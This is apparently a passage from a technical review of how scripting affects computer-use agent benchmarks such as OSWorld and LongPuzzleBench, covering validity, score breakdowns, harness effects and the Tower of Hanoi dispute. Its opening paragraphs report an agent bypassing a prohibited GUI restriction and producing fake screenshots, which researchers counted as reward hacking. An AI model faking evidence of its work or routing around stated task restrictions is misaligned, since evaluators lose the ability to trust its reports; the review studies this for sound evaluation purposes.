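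Li and colleagues don't apply the grouping consistently either. Their list of nine shortcuts that reduce a score to zero doesn't include using the command line instead of the GUI. When they inspected 39 trajectories by hand, they counted this bypass under both poor tool selection and reward hacking. They distinguish a bypass from ordinary tool misuse by whether the agent recognised the restriction, which is relevant to the agent's honesty but doesn't affect the test's validity.

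The Writer example doesn't show that a bypass alone is reward hacking, because the fake screenshots were enough to justify the zero. If GPT-5.5 had edited the XML, said so, and left notes where the screenshots should have been, it would have taken a prohibited route and failed a test of GUI skill, but it would not have deceived anyone. Such an edit could pass on OSWorld, where the same researchers told their judge to accept any route that really achieved the user's goal.

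## What a benchmark score says when some tasks are scripted

An evaluator who accepts the XML edit as a way to reorder sections still has to decide whether the pass shows that the agent can get office work done or that it can operate a word processor. People draw both conclusions from the same OSWorld scores.

### Construct validity and task validity

A test's construct is the ability or quality its designers want to measure. The test has construct validity if its scores support the conclusions people draw about that construct. The main reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The *Standards* treat validity as a property of a particular interpretation of the scores, so no test is valid for every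 purpose. A written driving exam can be good evidence that someone knows the rules of the road but poor evidence that they can park.

One kind of evidence in the *Standards* comes from response processes, meaning what people did to reach their answers. The example there is a test of mathematical reasoning, where correct answers don't show much reasoning if people can get them by following a standard algorithm that works only on those questions. When the test-takers are people, testers have to investigate this indirectly, for example by asking about their strategies or timing their responses. A computer-use agent's trajectory already records most of what it did, but a final-state checker doesn't use that record.

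Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, apply similar ideas to AI agents. They reviewed 17 popular benchmarks and wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which centres on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity means that the checker passes a run if and only if the agent really completed the task. Together they give a chain:

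ability ⇔ task success ⇔ pass

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks in detail and found task validity problems in seven and outcome validity problems in seven. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. It passed because some customers ask for things the airline doesn't allow, and the benchmark counts doing nothing as correct in those cases.

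For the blank-cells task, "if and only if" makes two claims about the target ability:

- *If* an agent has the ability, it can fill the cells.
- *Only if* it has the ability can it fill the cells.

When a benchmark is meant to measure GUI skill but agents can use scripts, a pass doesn't prove that an agent has that skill. An agent that can't reliably click on a cell can still fill the column with openpyxl and pass. A failure doesn't prove a lack of GUI skill either. An agent that can work a spreadsheet by hand is still able to do the task that way, but it may choose to write a script instead and could fail because the script is faulty.

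If a benchmark is meant to measure the ability to get computer work done, using a script doesn't by itself make the benchmark less valid, because writing a suitable script is part of that ability. But if the script also deletes a chart and the checker doesn't detect the deletion, the result lacks outcome validity, because the agent passed without properly finishing the work.

OSWorld's designers mostly meant to measure the broader construct. On the benchmark's website, Xie and colleagues say it covers open-ended computer tasks and discuss whether agents can serve as computer assistants. Others use the scores to support a narrower claim. Aggarwal and colleagues define computer-use agents as language model agents that interact with GUIs, and cite OSWorld-Verified scores as evidence that such agents have exceeded the human reference.

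### How much of OSWorld needs the interface

The more tasks an agent can script, the more scripts weaken the narrower claim. For Epoch AI's review, one author inspected every OSWorld task and judged whether an agent could complete it with only a terminal. If not, the author judged whether terminal commands and Python could replace much of the intended GUI use. A second author checked a random sample, and the published percentages reflect how often the two agreed.

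They estimated that about 15% of tasks need only a terminal. Some of these explicitly require one, such as force-quitting a program from the command line. In another 30%, scripts could replace much of the clicking, especially in spreadsheets. Together, the two groups make up about 160 of the 361 tasks.

In the later rerun by Li and colleagues, a GPT-5.5 agent that never saw the screen passed 79.1% of the tasks. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's estimate of what the tasks require, which two people made by inspecting them. Li and colleagues measured what one model could do without seeing the screen, and they gave it tools that Epoch AI's categories don't cover, including programmatic control of the browser.

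The two studies also treat the spreadsheet tasks differently. Epoch AI puts the blank-cells task in the 30% group because the agent first has to find out which file is open, which Epoch AI assumed would require interacting with the environment beyond the script. But an agent with a shell can often find the file by listing folders or running programs. People who judge tasks by inspection may therefore underestimate what a capable model can do without the interface.

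Neither figure shows how often agents script OSWorld tasks when they're free to choose. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install openpyxl and pandas for a task that involved putting contact details into a table, but did not count how often this happened. Without that count, nobody can tell how much of a published score comes from scripts.

### Splitting a score by route

With a count, the calculation would be simple. Sort an agent's runs by the route it took, so that each task belongs to one route, with a separate category for mixed runs if necessary. Let wₖ be the share of tasks on which the agent took route k, and sₖ its success rate on those tasks. Then

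score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ.

If the agent took route k on nₖ of N tasks and passed cₖ of them, that route by definition contributes cₖ/N to the score. This equals (nₖ/N) × (cₖ/nₖ), the share of tasks on which the agent took that route times its pass rate on those tasks.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Agent A clicks through every task. Agent B scripts 45% of them and clicks through the rest.

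| Agent and route | Share of tasks (%) | Success on those tasks (%) | Contribution to score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clicking | 100 | 80 | 80.0 |
| B, scripts | 45 | 98 | 44.1 |
| B, clicking | 55 | 65 | 35.8 |
| B, total | 100 | | 79.9 |

On 361 tasks, A would pass about 289 and B about 288, a difference too small to separate them on a leaderboard. But a company might want an agent for an old booking system that staff reach through a remote desktop, without access to a terminal or the files. B can't script there, so if each agent's success rate at clicking carries over, A will complete about 80% of similar tasks and B about 65%.

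That is a large assumption, because B chose which tasks to script. Its 65% success rate covers only the tasks it did by clicking, which could be unusually hard. For example, B may have scripted spreadsheet tasks that it could also have done easily by clicking, leaving only image editing tasks to click through. If B would have completed 90% of the scripted tasks by clicking, its clicking success rate across the whole benchmark would be 0.45 × 90 + 0.55 × 65, or about 76%. If it would have completed only 40% of them, the rate would be about 54%.

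B's overall clicking success would be 35.8% if it could have clicked through none of its scripted tasks, and 80.8%, slightly better than A, if it could have clicked through all of them. Even a full breakdown of B's runs wouldn't show where in that range the true figure lies. Similarly, B's 98% success on the tasks it chose to script doesn't mean that it could script 98% of the others.

Route choice can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a third agent, C, scripts 20% of the tasks with a 99% success rate and clicks through the other 80% with a 70% success rate. C has a higher success rate than B on both routes but a lower overall score, 75.8%, because it scripts less often than B. B is the better choice for getting the work done on this benchmark, but the ranking doesn't show which agent is better with a GUI. The success rates for each route don't settle that either, because B and C clicked through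 different sets of tasks. The numbers for C are also invented, but researchers have observed a change of ranking on puzzles.

### The same model in different harnesses

A change of harness can reverse a ranking too. Li and colleagues tested two models on WeaveBench in four harnesses, with the same tasks, judge and set of mouse and keyboard tools:

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7: passed (%) | GPT-5.5: passed (%) |
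|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 41.2 | 14.9 |
| OpenClaw | 35.1 | 33.3 |
| Hermes Agent | 28.1 | 31.6 |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 13.2 | 35.1 |

Opus 4.7 passed about 47 of the 114 tasks in Claude Code and 15 in Codex CLI. Each model did best in its own developer's harness and worst in the rival's. Opus 4.7 would therefore look far better than the other model if both were tested only in Claude Code, and far worse if both were tested only in Codex CLI.

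The pass rates make the change in the quality of the work look larger than it was. Opus 4.7's average score fell much less than its pass rate, from 0.53 in Claude Code to 0.38 in Codex CLI, so many of its Codex CLI runs must have earned partial credit without reaching the 0.8 needed to pass.

Li and colleagues suggest that the models are sensitive to a harness's tool descriptions, prompt wording and agent loop design. A harness can change both the shares and the success rates in the formula. If a screenshot tool is awkward to call, a model may use the shell more often and also click less accurately when it uses the screen. An evaluator can't separate these effects using the pass rates alone.

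Smaller changes to a harness can also affect scores. According to Steel.dev, which compiles published agent scores, Anthropic revised its OSWorld harness in 2026 by fixing a zoom tool and allowing up to 128,000 tokens per turn. Claude Mythos Preview's score rose from 79.6% in an earlier report to 85.4% with the revised harness. That 5.8-point difference is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

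### Current scores on OSWorld-Verified

XLANG Lab maintains the official leaderboard. To get a verified score, developers normally have to let the lab run their agent and disclose how it works, though trusted institutions can submit their own trajectories and monitoring data. The lab also lists self-reported scores separately. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official workbook of verified results as of 7 August 2026. These were the top eight entries, each with a limit of 100 steps:

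| Entry | Type | Coding action | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Agentic framework | Yes | 90.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | General model | No | 86.0 |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | Agentic framework | Yes | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | General model | No | 83.4 |
| Coasty CUA v1 | General model | Yes | 82.8 |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Agentic framework | Yes | 81.5 |
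| Muse Spark 1.1 | General model | No | 80.7 |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | Specialised model | No | 80.4 |

Xie and colleagues explain the types on the benchmark's website. A general model can hold a conversation or write programs as well as operate a computer, while developers train a specialised model just to operate computers. An agentic framework arranges one or more models into a workflow, where often one model plans and another locates things on the screen.

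The leaderboard's closest record of how an agent completed its tasks is the "coding action" column, which shows only whether the harness has a separate channel for running code. Claude Fable 5 is marked "no", but it could still have written scripts by opening a terminal with the keyboard. The "yes" label covers agents as different as CoAct-1, whose Programmer can write any Python code, and GTA1, whose prompt requires a ready-made tool for changing spreadsheet cells.

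Comparing entries that use the same model gives some idea of how much a code channel helps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% by itself and 81.5% in Pointer Agent, which has a code channel. But Steel.dev reports that Anthropic got 78.5% from the same model with a revised harness, and the listed changes were the zoom tool and the token limit. Harness improvements unrelated to code might therefore explain much of Pointer Agent's lead.

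Results with Claude Opus 4.5 are just as mixed. Three frameworks with a code channel scored 66.0%, 74.5% and 76.3% with single attempts, and one without a code channel scored 67.1%. When Epoch AI wrote its review, entries with code tools scored considerably higher on the leaderboard than GUI-only agents, but this wasn't a controlled comparison, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of scripting.

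The step limit and the number of attempts also affect scores a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. A tight limit should favour scripts, since they usually need fewer steps. The leaderboard marks entries that make several attempts and choose one. Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% with single attempts and 69.9% when it could choose from ten.

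Small gaps between entries mean little because most entries were run only once. The workbook lists a standard deviation of 0.0 for these entries only because there was no second run. The gap between Pointer Agent with Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5, for example, is less than one task.

Newer results suggest that the best models are close to the maximum score on OSWorld. In September 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues published results for a representative subset of 50 tasks, which they chose after removing tasks that depend on the live internet. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 tied for the top score of 91.6%. These scores include partial credit, so they aren't directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

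GPT-6 Astra, at its lowest reasoning setting, performed consistently across five runs. It got full credit on 42 of the 50 tasks in every run, on two tasks in four of the five runs, and on the other six in none. Some of those six may be beyond the model, but some may be faulty, since Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld tasks. Several models are tied at the top, so a buyer can learn more from how each one reaches its result than from a more precise score.

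*OSWorld 2.0* leaves more room for improvement. GPT-6 Astra's best result there was 76.9%, again with partial credit and on a subset of the tasks (52). Epoch AI charts a stricter measure for that benchmark, the percentage of tasks on which an agent passes every checkpoint, so people comparing scores need to check which measure each score uses.

### Comparisons over time

Among entries without a code channel and with a limit of 100 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4% in July 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August 2026. Some of this increase could come from scripting more often, which can raise a score without any improvement in clicking or scripting, so the scores alone don't show that Claude models became about twice as good at using a GUI. If an earlier version of the invented Agent B had scripted only 10% of the tasks, with the same success rates of 98% with scripts and 65% with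 the GUI, it would have scored 68.3%. Scripting 45% of the tasks adds about 11.5 points, even though B is no better at either method.

Scripts alone probably can't explain the real increase. Suppose Epoch AI's 45% is the most an agent can script, and Claude Fable 5 scripted and passed all of those tasks. It would still have needed to pass about 75% of the remaining tasks to reach 86.0%, which would be strong evidence of GUI skill. But this conclusion depends heavily on the 45% figure. If scripts could cover as many tasks as the agent without a screen passed, about 79%, the model would have needed to pass only about a third of the rest.

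Tests without terminal access provide better evidence. Zhou and colleagues tested GUI agents that could not open a terminal, and the best still passed 59.1% of the tasks. These tasks differ from OSWorld's, so the scores aren't comparable, but an agent that depended on scripts would not have done so well.

Changes to the benchmark also affect the two routes differently. XLANG Lab describes a 2025 repair that improved how spreadsheet checkers handle calculated and manually entered data. Some scripts write finished numbers where a person would enter a formula, so a more tolerant checker could raise the success rate of scripts more than that of clicking. Part of an agent's improvement between versions might then come from the checker. XLANG Lab publishes the trajectories behind all verified results, so researchers could sort at least those runs by route and see how each route's share has changed.

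### Comparisons with people

Most claims that agents have surpassed people on OSWorld rely on the 72.36% that students scored before XLANG Lab repaired the tasks. Even if the tasks were identical, people and agents would probably have earned their scores by different methods. Epoch AI says that a person would not fill blank cells by writing Python, and most office workers couldn't.

The invented Agent B scores 79.9%, well above the students' score. In the booking system, where it has to click, it would complete about 65% of the tasks, which is below the students' score. B could therefore be "better than people at computer tasks" on the benchmark as a whole but worse at the job the company has in mind. A fair comparison of GUI skill would test people and agents under the same restrictions.

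### Steps and speed

Scripts also distort measures of efficiency. Abhyankar and colleagues intended the human action sequences in *OSWorld-Human* as a baseline for the number of steps a task requires. Two graduate students performed each sequence and confirmed that it passed. Outside operating-system tasks, the sequences use programmatic methods only if the task's original source did, because Abhyankar and colleagues did not expect a typical user to be able to write scripts. They allowed keyboard shortcuts.

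The average Calc task took 13.6 actions, or 5.9 steps when each group of actions counts as one. The average GIMP task took 4.6 actions, or 3.2 steps. Spreadsheet tasks involve many actions on a screen that barely changes, which is also why they suit scripts.

Abhyankar and colleagues then proposed a score that rewards efficient success. For each task, let r be 1 if the agent passed and 0 if it failed, let t_exp be the number of steps in the human sequence and t_actual the number the agent took. The score is the average over all tasks of

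r × t_exp / t_actual.

In a 2025 evaluation, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 passed 41.4% of the tasks, but its efficiency score was 28.2% against single actions and 17.4% against grouped ones. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

The researchers say that this score ranges from 0 to 1, but that holds only if no agent takes fewer steps than the human sequence, and an agent that writes a script can. If a spreadsheet task takes a person 14 actions and an agent does it in 4 steps, the ratio is 3.5. One such success and six failures would average 0.5, the same as an agent that passed every task in twice as many steps as the human sequence. As agents script more tasks, the score would increasingly reflect whether they chose to write a script and would be a poor measure of how efficiently they use an interface.

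Average step counts can be broken down by route, just as success rates can. If the hypothetical Agent B needed 6 steps for each scripted task and 20 for each clicked one, it would average 13.7 steps per task. If Agent A also needed 20 steps per clicked task, it would look much slower than Agent B, even though both would take the same number of steps when clicking.

Batching makes step counts even harder to compare. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, Kimi K3 at high reasoning effort averaged about 9 batches of actions per task, close to GPT-6 Astra's 7. But its batches contained a total of about 114 individual actions per task, compared with about 20 for Astra.

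Time is easier to compare than steps because a minute is the same length whether the agent writes a script or uses the interface. Agents are much faster now than in 2025, when Abhyankar and colleagues reported that one took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs. They thought most people would need less than 30 seconds. Model calls for planning and for reviewing the last action took between 75% and 94% of the time, and later steps could take three times as long as early ones because each prompt included the whole history. A script that reduces the number of steps in a run therefore removes the slowest ones.

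GPT-6 Astra averaged 89.5 seconds on the 50-task subset, compared with the students' median of 111.94 seconds on the original benchmark. The agent therefore appears somewhat faster than people, though the tasks differ and the first figure is a mean while the second is a median.

A short run doesn't prove that the agent wrote a script, either. In one Calc task in the subset, the agent has to clean up a column of movie titles, and GPT-6 Astra got full credit in all five of its runs. In the longest, which took seven batches and 97.4 seconds, it entered a formula separately in successive rows and went back to the paste dialog. In the shortest, which took two batches and 40.3 seconds, it still used the spreadsheet's own interface throughout. It selected the whole column, entered the formula once with a keyboard shortcut that fills the selection, and saved the file.

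## Puzzles solved by looking and puzzles solved by program

When an agent scripts a spreadsheet task, the script mostly replaces clicking and typing. On a puzzle, the script can also do the planning that the test is meant to measure, so puzzles show most clearly what a script takes over from the model.

### LongPuzzleBench

*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on the same puzzles. The benchmark has 114 levels in six browser games, grouped into 16 objectives. Each objective is one game at one difficulty, usually with three to ten levels, and the agent has 60 minutes to solve them all in order. In two of the games, a legal move can make a level unsolvable without warning, so the agent has to notice the dead end and undo or restart.

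Ten general-purpose models attempted each objective once in each of two settings, both in the Codex harness. In the GUI setting, their only tool sent clicks, drags and key presses and returned a screenshot after every call. In the code setting, they could also write and run JavaScript on the screenshots and anything derived from them.

In both settings, agents had to make every move through mouse or keyboard input. The rules prohibited reading the game's source code, the page's structure or any hidden state, and Zhang and colleagues found no such access in the runs they scored. An agent with code could therefore write a solver, but it couldn't change the board directly the way openpyxl changes a workbook.

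### One game by both routes

In Maze Paint, each swipe sends a ball sliding through a maze, painting the cells it crosses. The level ends when every open cell is painted. Nearly every early swipe paints something new, but the last few cells may be reachable only by sliding back and forth over painted ones. The shortest solutions to the ten Hard levels take 18 to 25 swipes.

An agent in the GUI setting looks at the maze, chooses one or more swipes, and looks again. Agents often went in circles near the end. Once four fifths of the board was painted, only 15% of valid moves in failed attempts painted a new cell, and 30% returned to an exact earlier position. In successful attempts, the figures were 50% and 6%.

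An agent with code can solve the level like this:

1. It takes a screenshot and transcribes the maze into a grid of walls and open cells, with the ball's position.
2. It runs a search. The program tries each direction from the starting position, works out where the ball would stop and which cells it would paint, and stores the result. It then does the same from each stored result, skipping any combination of ball position and painted cells that it has already seen, until every cell has paint.
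3. It converts the list of directions into swipes and sends them to the game in a loop.
4. It checks the screen and moves on to the next level.

The program records every position it has tried, so it can't go in circles. It finds the route, but the model still has to read the maze correctly and get the rules right.

GPT-5.6-Sol ran out of time on Maze Paint Hard with nine of the ten levels solved when it could use only the GUI. It made 47 to 84 tool calls per level, half of them to look at the screen. With code, it finished all ten levels in under 18 minutes, and most levels after the first took three or four calls.

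### The scores

The main score is the percentage of objectives an agent completed, averaged within each game and then across the six games. The table's last column gives the native GUI action ratio, which is the percentage of an agent's steps in the code setting that only looked at the screen or sent ordinary GUI input.

| Model | GUI only (%) | With code (%) | Change (points) | Native GUI action ratio (%) |
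|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 91.7 | 91.7 | 0.0 | 65.7 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 82.8 | 80.0 | −2.8 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 71.1 | 88.3 | +17.2 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.7 | 70.6 | +13.9 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 53.9 | 67.2 | +13.3 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 53.9 | 76.1 | +22.2 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 48.3 | 45.0 | −3.3 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 45.0 | 39.4 | −5.6 | 52.5 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 33.9 | 36.1 | +2.2 | 65.4 |
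| GLM-5.3-Flash | 33.9 | 39.4 | +5.5 | 51.0 |

Six of the ten models did better with code, three did worse, and GPT-6-Astra scored the same. GPT-6-Sol beat GPT-5.6-Sol by almost 12 points with only the GUI, but lost to it by more than 8 points with code.

That reversal is less solid than it looks, because GPT-5.6-Sol's 17.2 extra points came from three objectives: Maze Paint Hard, the Extreme tier of a sorting game called Nut and Bolt, and the Hard tier of Color Connect, in which the player joins matching colours with paths that don't overlap. Color Connect Hard alone was worth 8.3 points, because that game has only two objectives. In the GUI setting, GPT-5.6-Sol had stopped after two of that tier's ten levels, with time left.

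GPT-6-Sol did the opposite. It solved all ten levels of Color Connect Hard with the GUI, but in the code setting it gave up before solving any. Both models completed all the other objectives in the code setting except the same two, so they would tie there without Color Connect Hard. The reversal depends on a single run that GPT-6-Sol abandoned, and it might well disappear if that run were repeated.

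GPT-6-Astra completed 15 of the 16 objectives both with the GUI and with code, but it was faster with code, solving 24.9 levels an hour compared with 15.1. The objective it missed in both settings was Bolt Unscrew Hard, where the player frees boards by moving screws into a few spare holes. The level ends if the player fills the last hole without freeing a board. No agent in either setting solved more than four of the game's eight levels.

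Code may have helped less on Bolt Unscrew because the puzzle is harder to transcribe. An agent would have to work out from the picture which screws hold which boards before a program could search for a solution. Zhang and colleagues report that agents often wrote searches for Maze Paint, Nut and Bolt, and Color Connect, which reduce easily to grids or lists, but they don't mention any for Bolt Unscrew.

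### Deadlines and giving up

Code raised scores mainly by saving time. Zhang and colleagues compared 591 levels that the same model had solved both with code and with the GUI. On levels where the agent with code had computed something, it typically took 60% of the time it needed with the GUI, compared with 94% on levels where it had only sent GUI input.

Writing code saves time, which helps only if the agent would otherwise run out of it. Of the 160 GUI runs, 84 succeeded, 41 hit the deadline, and 35 ended because the agent gave up. With code, the same models completed 11 of the 41 objectives where they had run out of time and four of the 35 where they had given up. In ten of the 11 that had run out of time, the GUI agent was still solving levels in the last 15 minutes before the deadline. A longer time limit would therefore probably have reduced the benefit of code.

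Code runs also failed for reasons unrelated to the puzzles. On seven objectives, a model succeeded with the GUI but not with code, and in six of those cases it stopped the code run early. Some of the gains from code also came from a model stopping early in the GUI setting. On Color Connect Easy, GPT-6-Luna quit after 30 calls in the GUI setting without solving a level, but made 171 calls in the code setting and solved five. It rarely computed anything in the code setting, so its higher score there probably had little to do with programs.

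### The native GUI action ratio

To calculate the ratio, Zhang and colleagues count each tool call, or explicit final answer, as one step:

ratio = 100 × native steps / all steps

A step is native if it only looks at the screen or sends clicks, drags or key presses at given coordinates, either singly or in a fixed batch. A call that mixes computation with GUI input counts as non-native. In the code setting, GPT-5.6-Sol took 1,438 steps, of which 122 (8.5%) were native. GPT-6-Astra took 1,110, of which 729 (65.7%) were native.

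The ratio doesn't reliably predict how much a model gained from code. The three models with the lowest ratios all gained at least 13 points, but Kimi K3 gained 13.9 points with a ratio of 59.3%, and GPT-5.6-Terra lost 3.3 points with a ratio of 33.1%.

One reason is that the ratio counts calls, and a single call can carry out a whole solution. Across the ten models, calls involving computation made up 20.1% of all calls in the code setting but sent 56.3% of the inputs. So an agent could spend most of its calls looking and clicking while a program chose most of its moves.

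The non-native category also includes steps that solve nothing, such as waiting, handling files and giving a final answer. About 35% of GPT-6-Luna's steps were non-native, but only 3.3% of its calls involved computation.

An overall ratio also doesn't show which puzzles an agent used code for. GPT-6-Astra's overall ratio was 65.7%, but it mostly clicked through the easy levels of Maze Paint and Nut and Bolt and used code on the hard ones. Its ratio was 92% on Maze Paint Easy and 20% on Maze Paint Hard. On Nut and Bolt, it was 100% on the Easy tier and 26 to 48% on the others.

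Code use alone would not predict the gain from code, because the gain also depends on how well the model does without it. Without code, Astra had almost nothing left to gain, while Kimi K3 had run out of time on eight objectives.

### What the comparison leaves open

The GUI and code settings differed in more than permission to run code. The GUI tool sent a screenshot after every call, while agents in the code setting could ask for one when they needed it. The tool also took longer per call in the code setting, with a median of 0.63 seconds compared with 0.30 in the GUI setting. Qwen3.8 Flash gained the most from code even though its context window was about an eighth as large in the code setting as in the GUI setting. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the score differences to the settings as a whole, not to code alone.

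The human benchmark comes from one player, who completed all 16 objectives using the GUI under the same time limit. Bolt Unscrew Hard took that player 2,500 presses and 52 restarts. This shows that a person can complete the objectives, but not how most people would perform.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In 2025, researchers argued about programs and a much older puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and n discs of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

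To move n discs, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1,

which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, but the program that prints them stays the same length:

```python
def hanoi(n, source, spare, target):
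    if n == 0:
        return
    hanoi(n - 1, source, target, spare)
    print(n, source, target)     # move disc n
    hanoi(n - 1, spare, source, target)

hanoi(3, 0, 1, 2)
```

This prints the seven moves for three discs. Changing only the 3 in the last line to 20 prints the 1,048,575 moves for 20 discs.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) to test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The models had no tools and had to write out every move, and a simulator checked each one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs and soon fell to almost zero.

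Two further results suggested that length alone didn't explain the collapse. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, the models used fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Sceptics took the paper as evidence that even the latest reasoning models can't reason reliably beyond what they saw in training (for example, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM).

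Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied in the same month that the experiment had mostly measured how much the models could write. At an estimated ten tokens per move, the answers grow like this:

| Discs | Moves | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |
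| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 |

Shojaee and colleagues allowed at most 64,000 tokens, too few for a full answer with 13 discs. Lawsen then asked several models for a Lua function that would print the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always wrote a correct one, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a statistical sample.

The token limit can't explain the original collapse, because an answer for eight discs needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that models failed well below the limit and suggests that they chose to stop. In one replication, a model wrote that it was cutting the list short to save space. But a decision to stop would explain only an incomplete list, not an illegal move.

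In a revised version answering their critics, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight discs, the first error typically came about 40 moves into the 255-move solution. Removing the randomness from one model's output didn't prevent the collapse. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of a small model, Qwen3-4B, losing track while solving the puzzle with seven discs. It made 22 correct moves and then an illegal one, continued for another 40 moves, and reported at move 63 that it had finished, although the puzzle takes 127.

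Lawsen was right that some larger versions of River Crossing, another of the four puzzles, had no solution, and that the models had received zeros for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those versions, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 discs. They point out that models had already begun to fail River Crossing at a solvable size that takes only 11 moves.

The remaining disagreement is about what the puzzle should measure. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that asks for tools to a student who wants to use software on an integration exam. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. They say that letting a model use tools here would reveal nothing about its reasoning, because standard programs for these puzzles are probably in its training data.

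That is a good objection to Lawsen's Lua test, since a model could pass it by reproducing a memorized textbook function. But it also weakens Apple's finding that giving models the Tower of Hanoi algorithm didn't improve their performance. The blogger Sean Goedecke argued that models have already learned the algorithm, so providing it shouldn't help much. If so, writing out the moves mostly tests whether a model can carry out a known method without mistakes. Familiarity may not be the whole explanation, though, because Shojaee and colleagues saw the same lack of improvement on Checkers Jumping, which they think models have learned less well.

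### What later experiments found

*Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (2025) describes a later rerun of Apple's puzzles by other researchers, who gave the models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad. With these tools, reasoning models outperformed non-reasoning ones across difficulty levels.

Not every tool helps, however. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models played the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time through tool calls and saw the position after each move. Their performance still collapsed, and no later than without the tool. The tool only carried out the moves, so the models had to choose each one themselves, which a program would have done for them.

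Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got language models to solve the puzzle with 20 discs without a program choosing the moves. Their system, MAKER, uses a separate model call for each move, so earlier moves don't clutter the context. It repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, and discards badly formed responses. Suppose one call is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree. The vote then picks the right move with probability

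1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If p is 0.99, a system that makes one call per move will fail after about 100 moves on average. By this formula, the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error is about 34% with k = 3 and about 99% with k = 4.

MAKER used relatively small models without extended reasoning and made no errors. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that code could solve the puzzle, but write that "producing solutions is not the point". They wanted to know whether models could reliably carry out a very long procedure. Ordinary software passed the position from one call to the next, so the result shows what models can do inside a well-designed harness, not that a single model can keep track of a million moves.

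Researchers still give models the puzzle without tools to study execution. In *LEAD* (2026), researchers gave models the optimal strategy and had them write out each move and the resulting position, so that the researchers could tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in updating the board. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the collapse persists in tests on nine puzzle families, including the Tower of Hanoi.

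A tool can also raise scores by showing a model its mistakes. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking solved none of 30 puzzles when it had to answer directly, but solved 30% when it could work in steps and check its progress. With extended thinking, on a larger set, the same change added only 4.8 points.

### Programs in ARC-AGI-3

A model can't recall a ready-made solver for a game it has never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The agent uses simple game commands, so skill with a mouse doesn't matter. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), published before the benchmark's launch, says the scoring should make it possible to compare how efficiently people and AI systems use their actions.

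According to *VISTA* (2026), most existing approaches have the agent express the game as a program, which it can run, check and search for good moves. If the score counts only actions in the game, moves the agent tries in the program don't add to that count.

Writing this kind of program requires more than writing a Tower of Hanoi solver, because the agent first has to work out how the game behaves. The benchmark's aims include testing whether an agent can explore, form a model of the game, and plan. A correct program would be some evidence of the first two, but the search would still do much of the planning. *VISTA* notes that more visually complex games may be harder to express as programs.

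People can also write the search program in advance. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes one that was entered in the benchmark's preview competition. It needed no training and explored each game systematically, tracking the states it had reached. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels and came third on the private leaderboard, well ahead of agents built on the best language models of the time. It was not a script by the definition used for computer-use agents, because no agent wrote it during the task, but the competition ranked it alongside agents that had to work out for themselves how to explore.

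## Whether a working script shows that the agent has the ability

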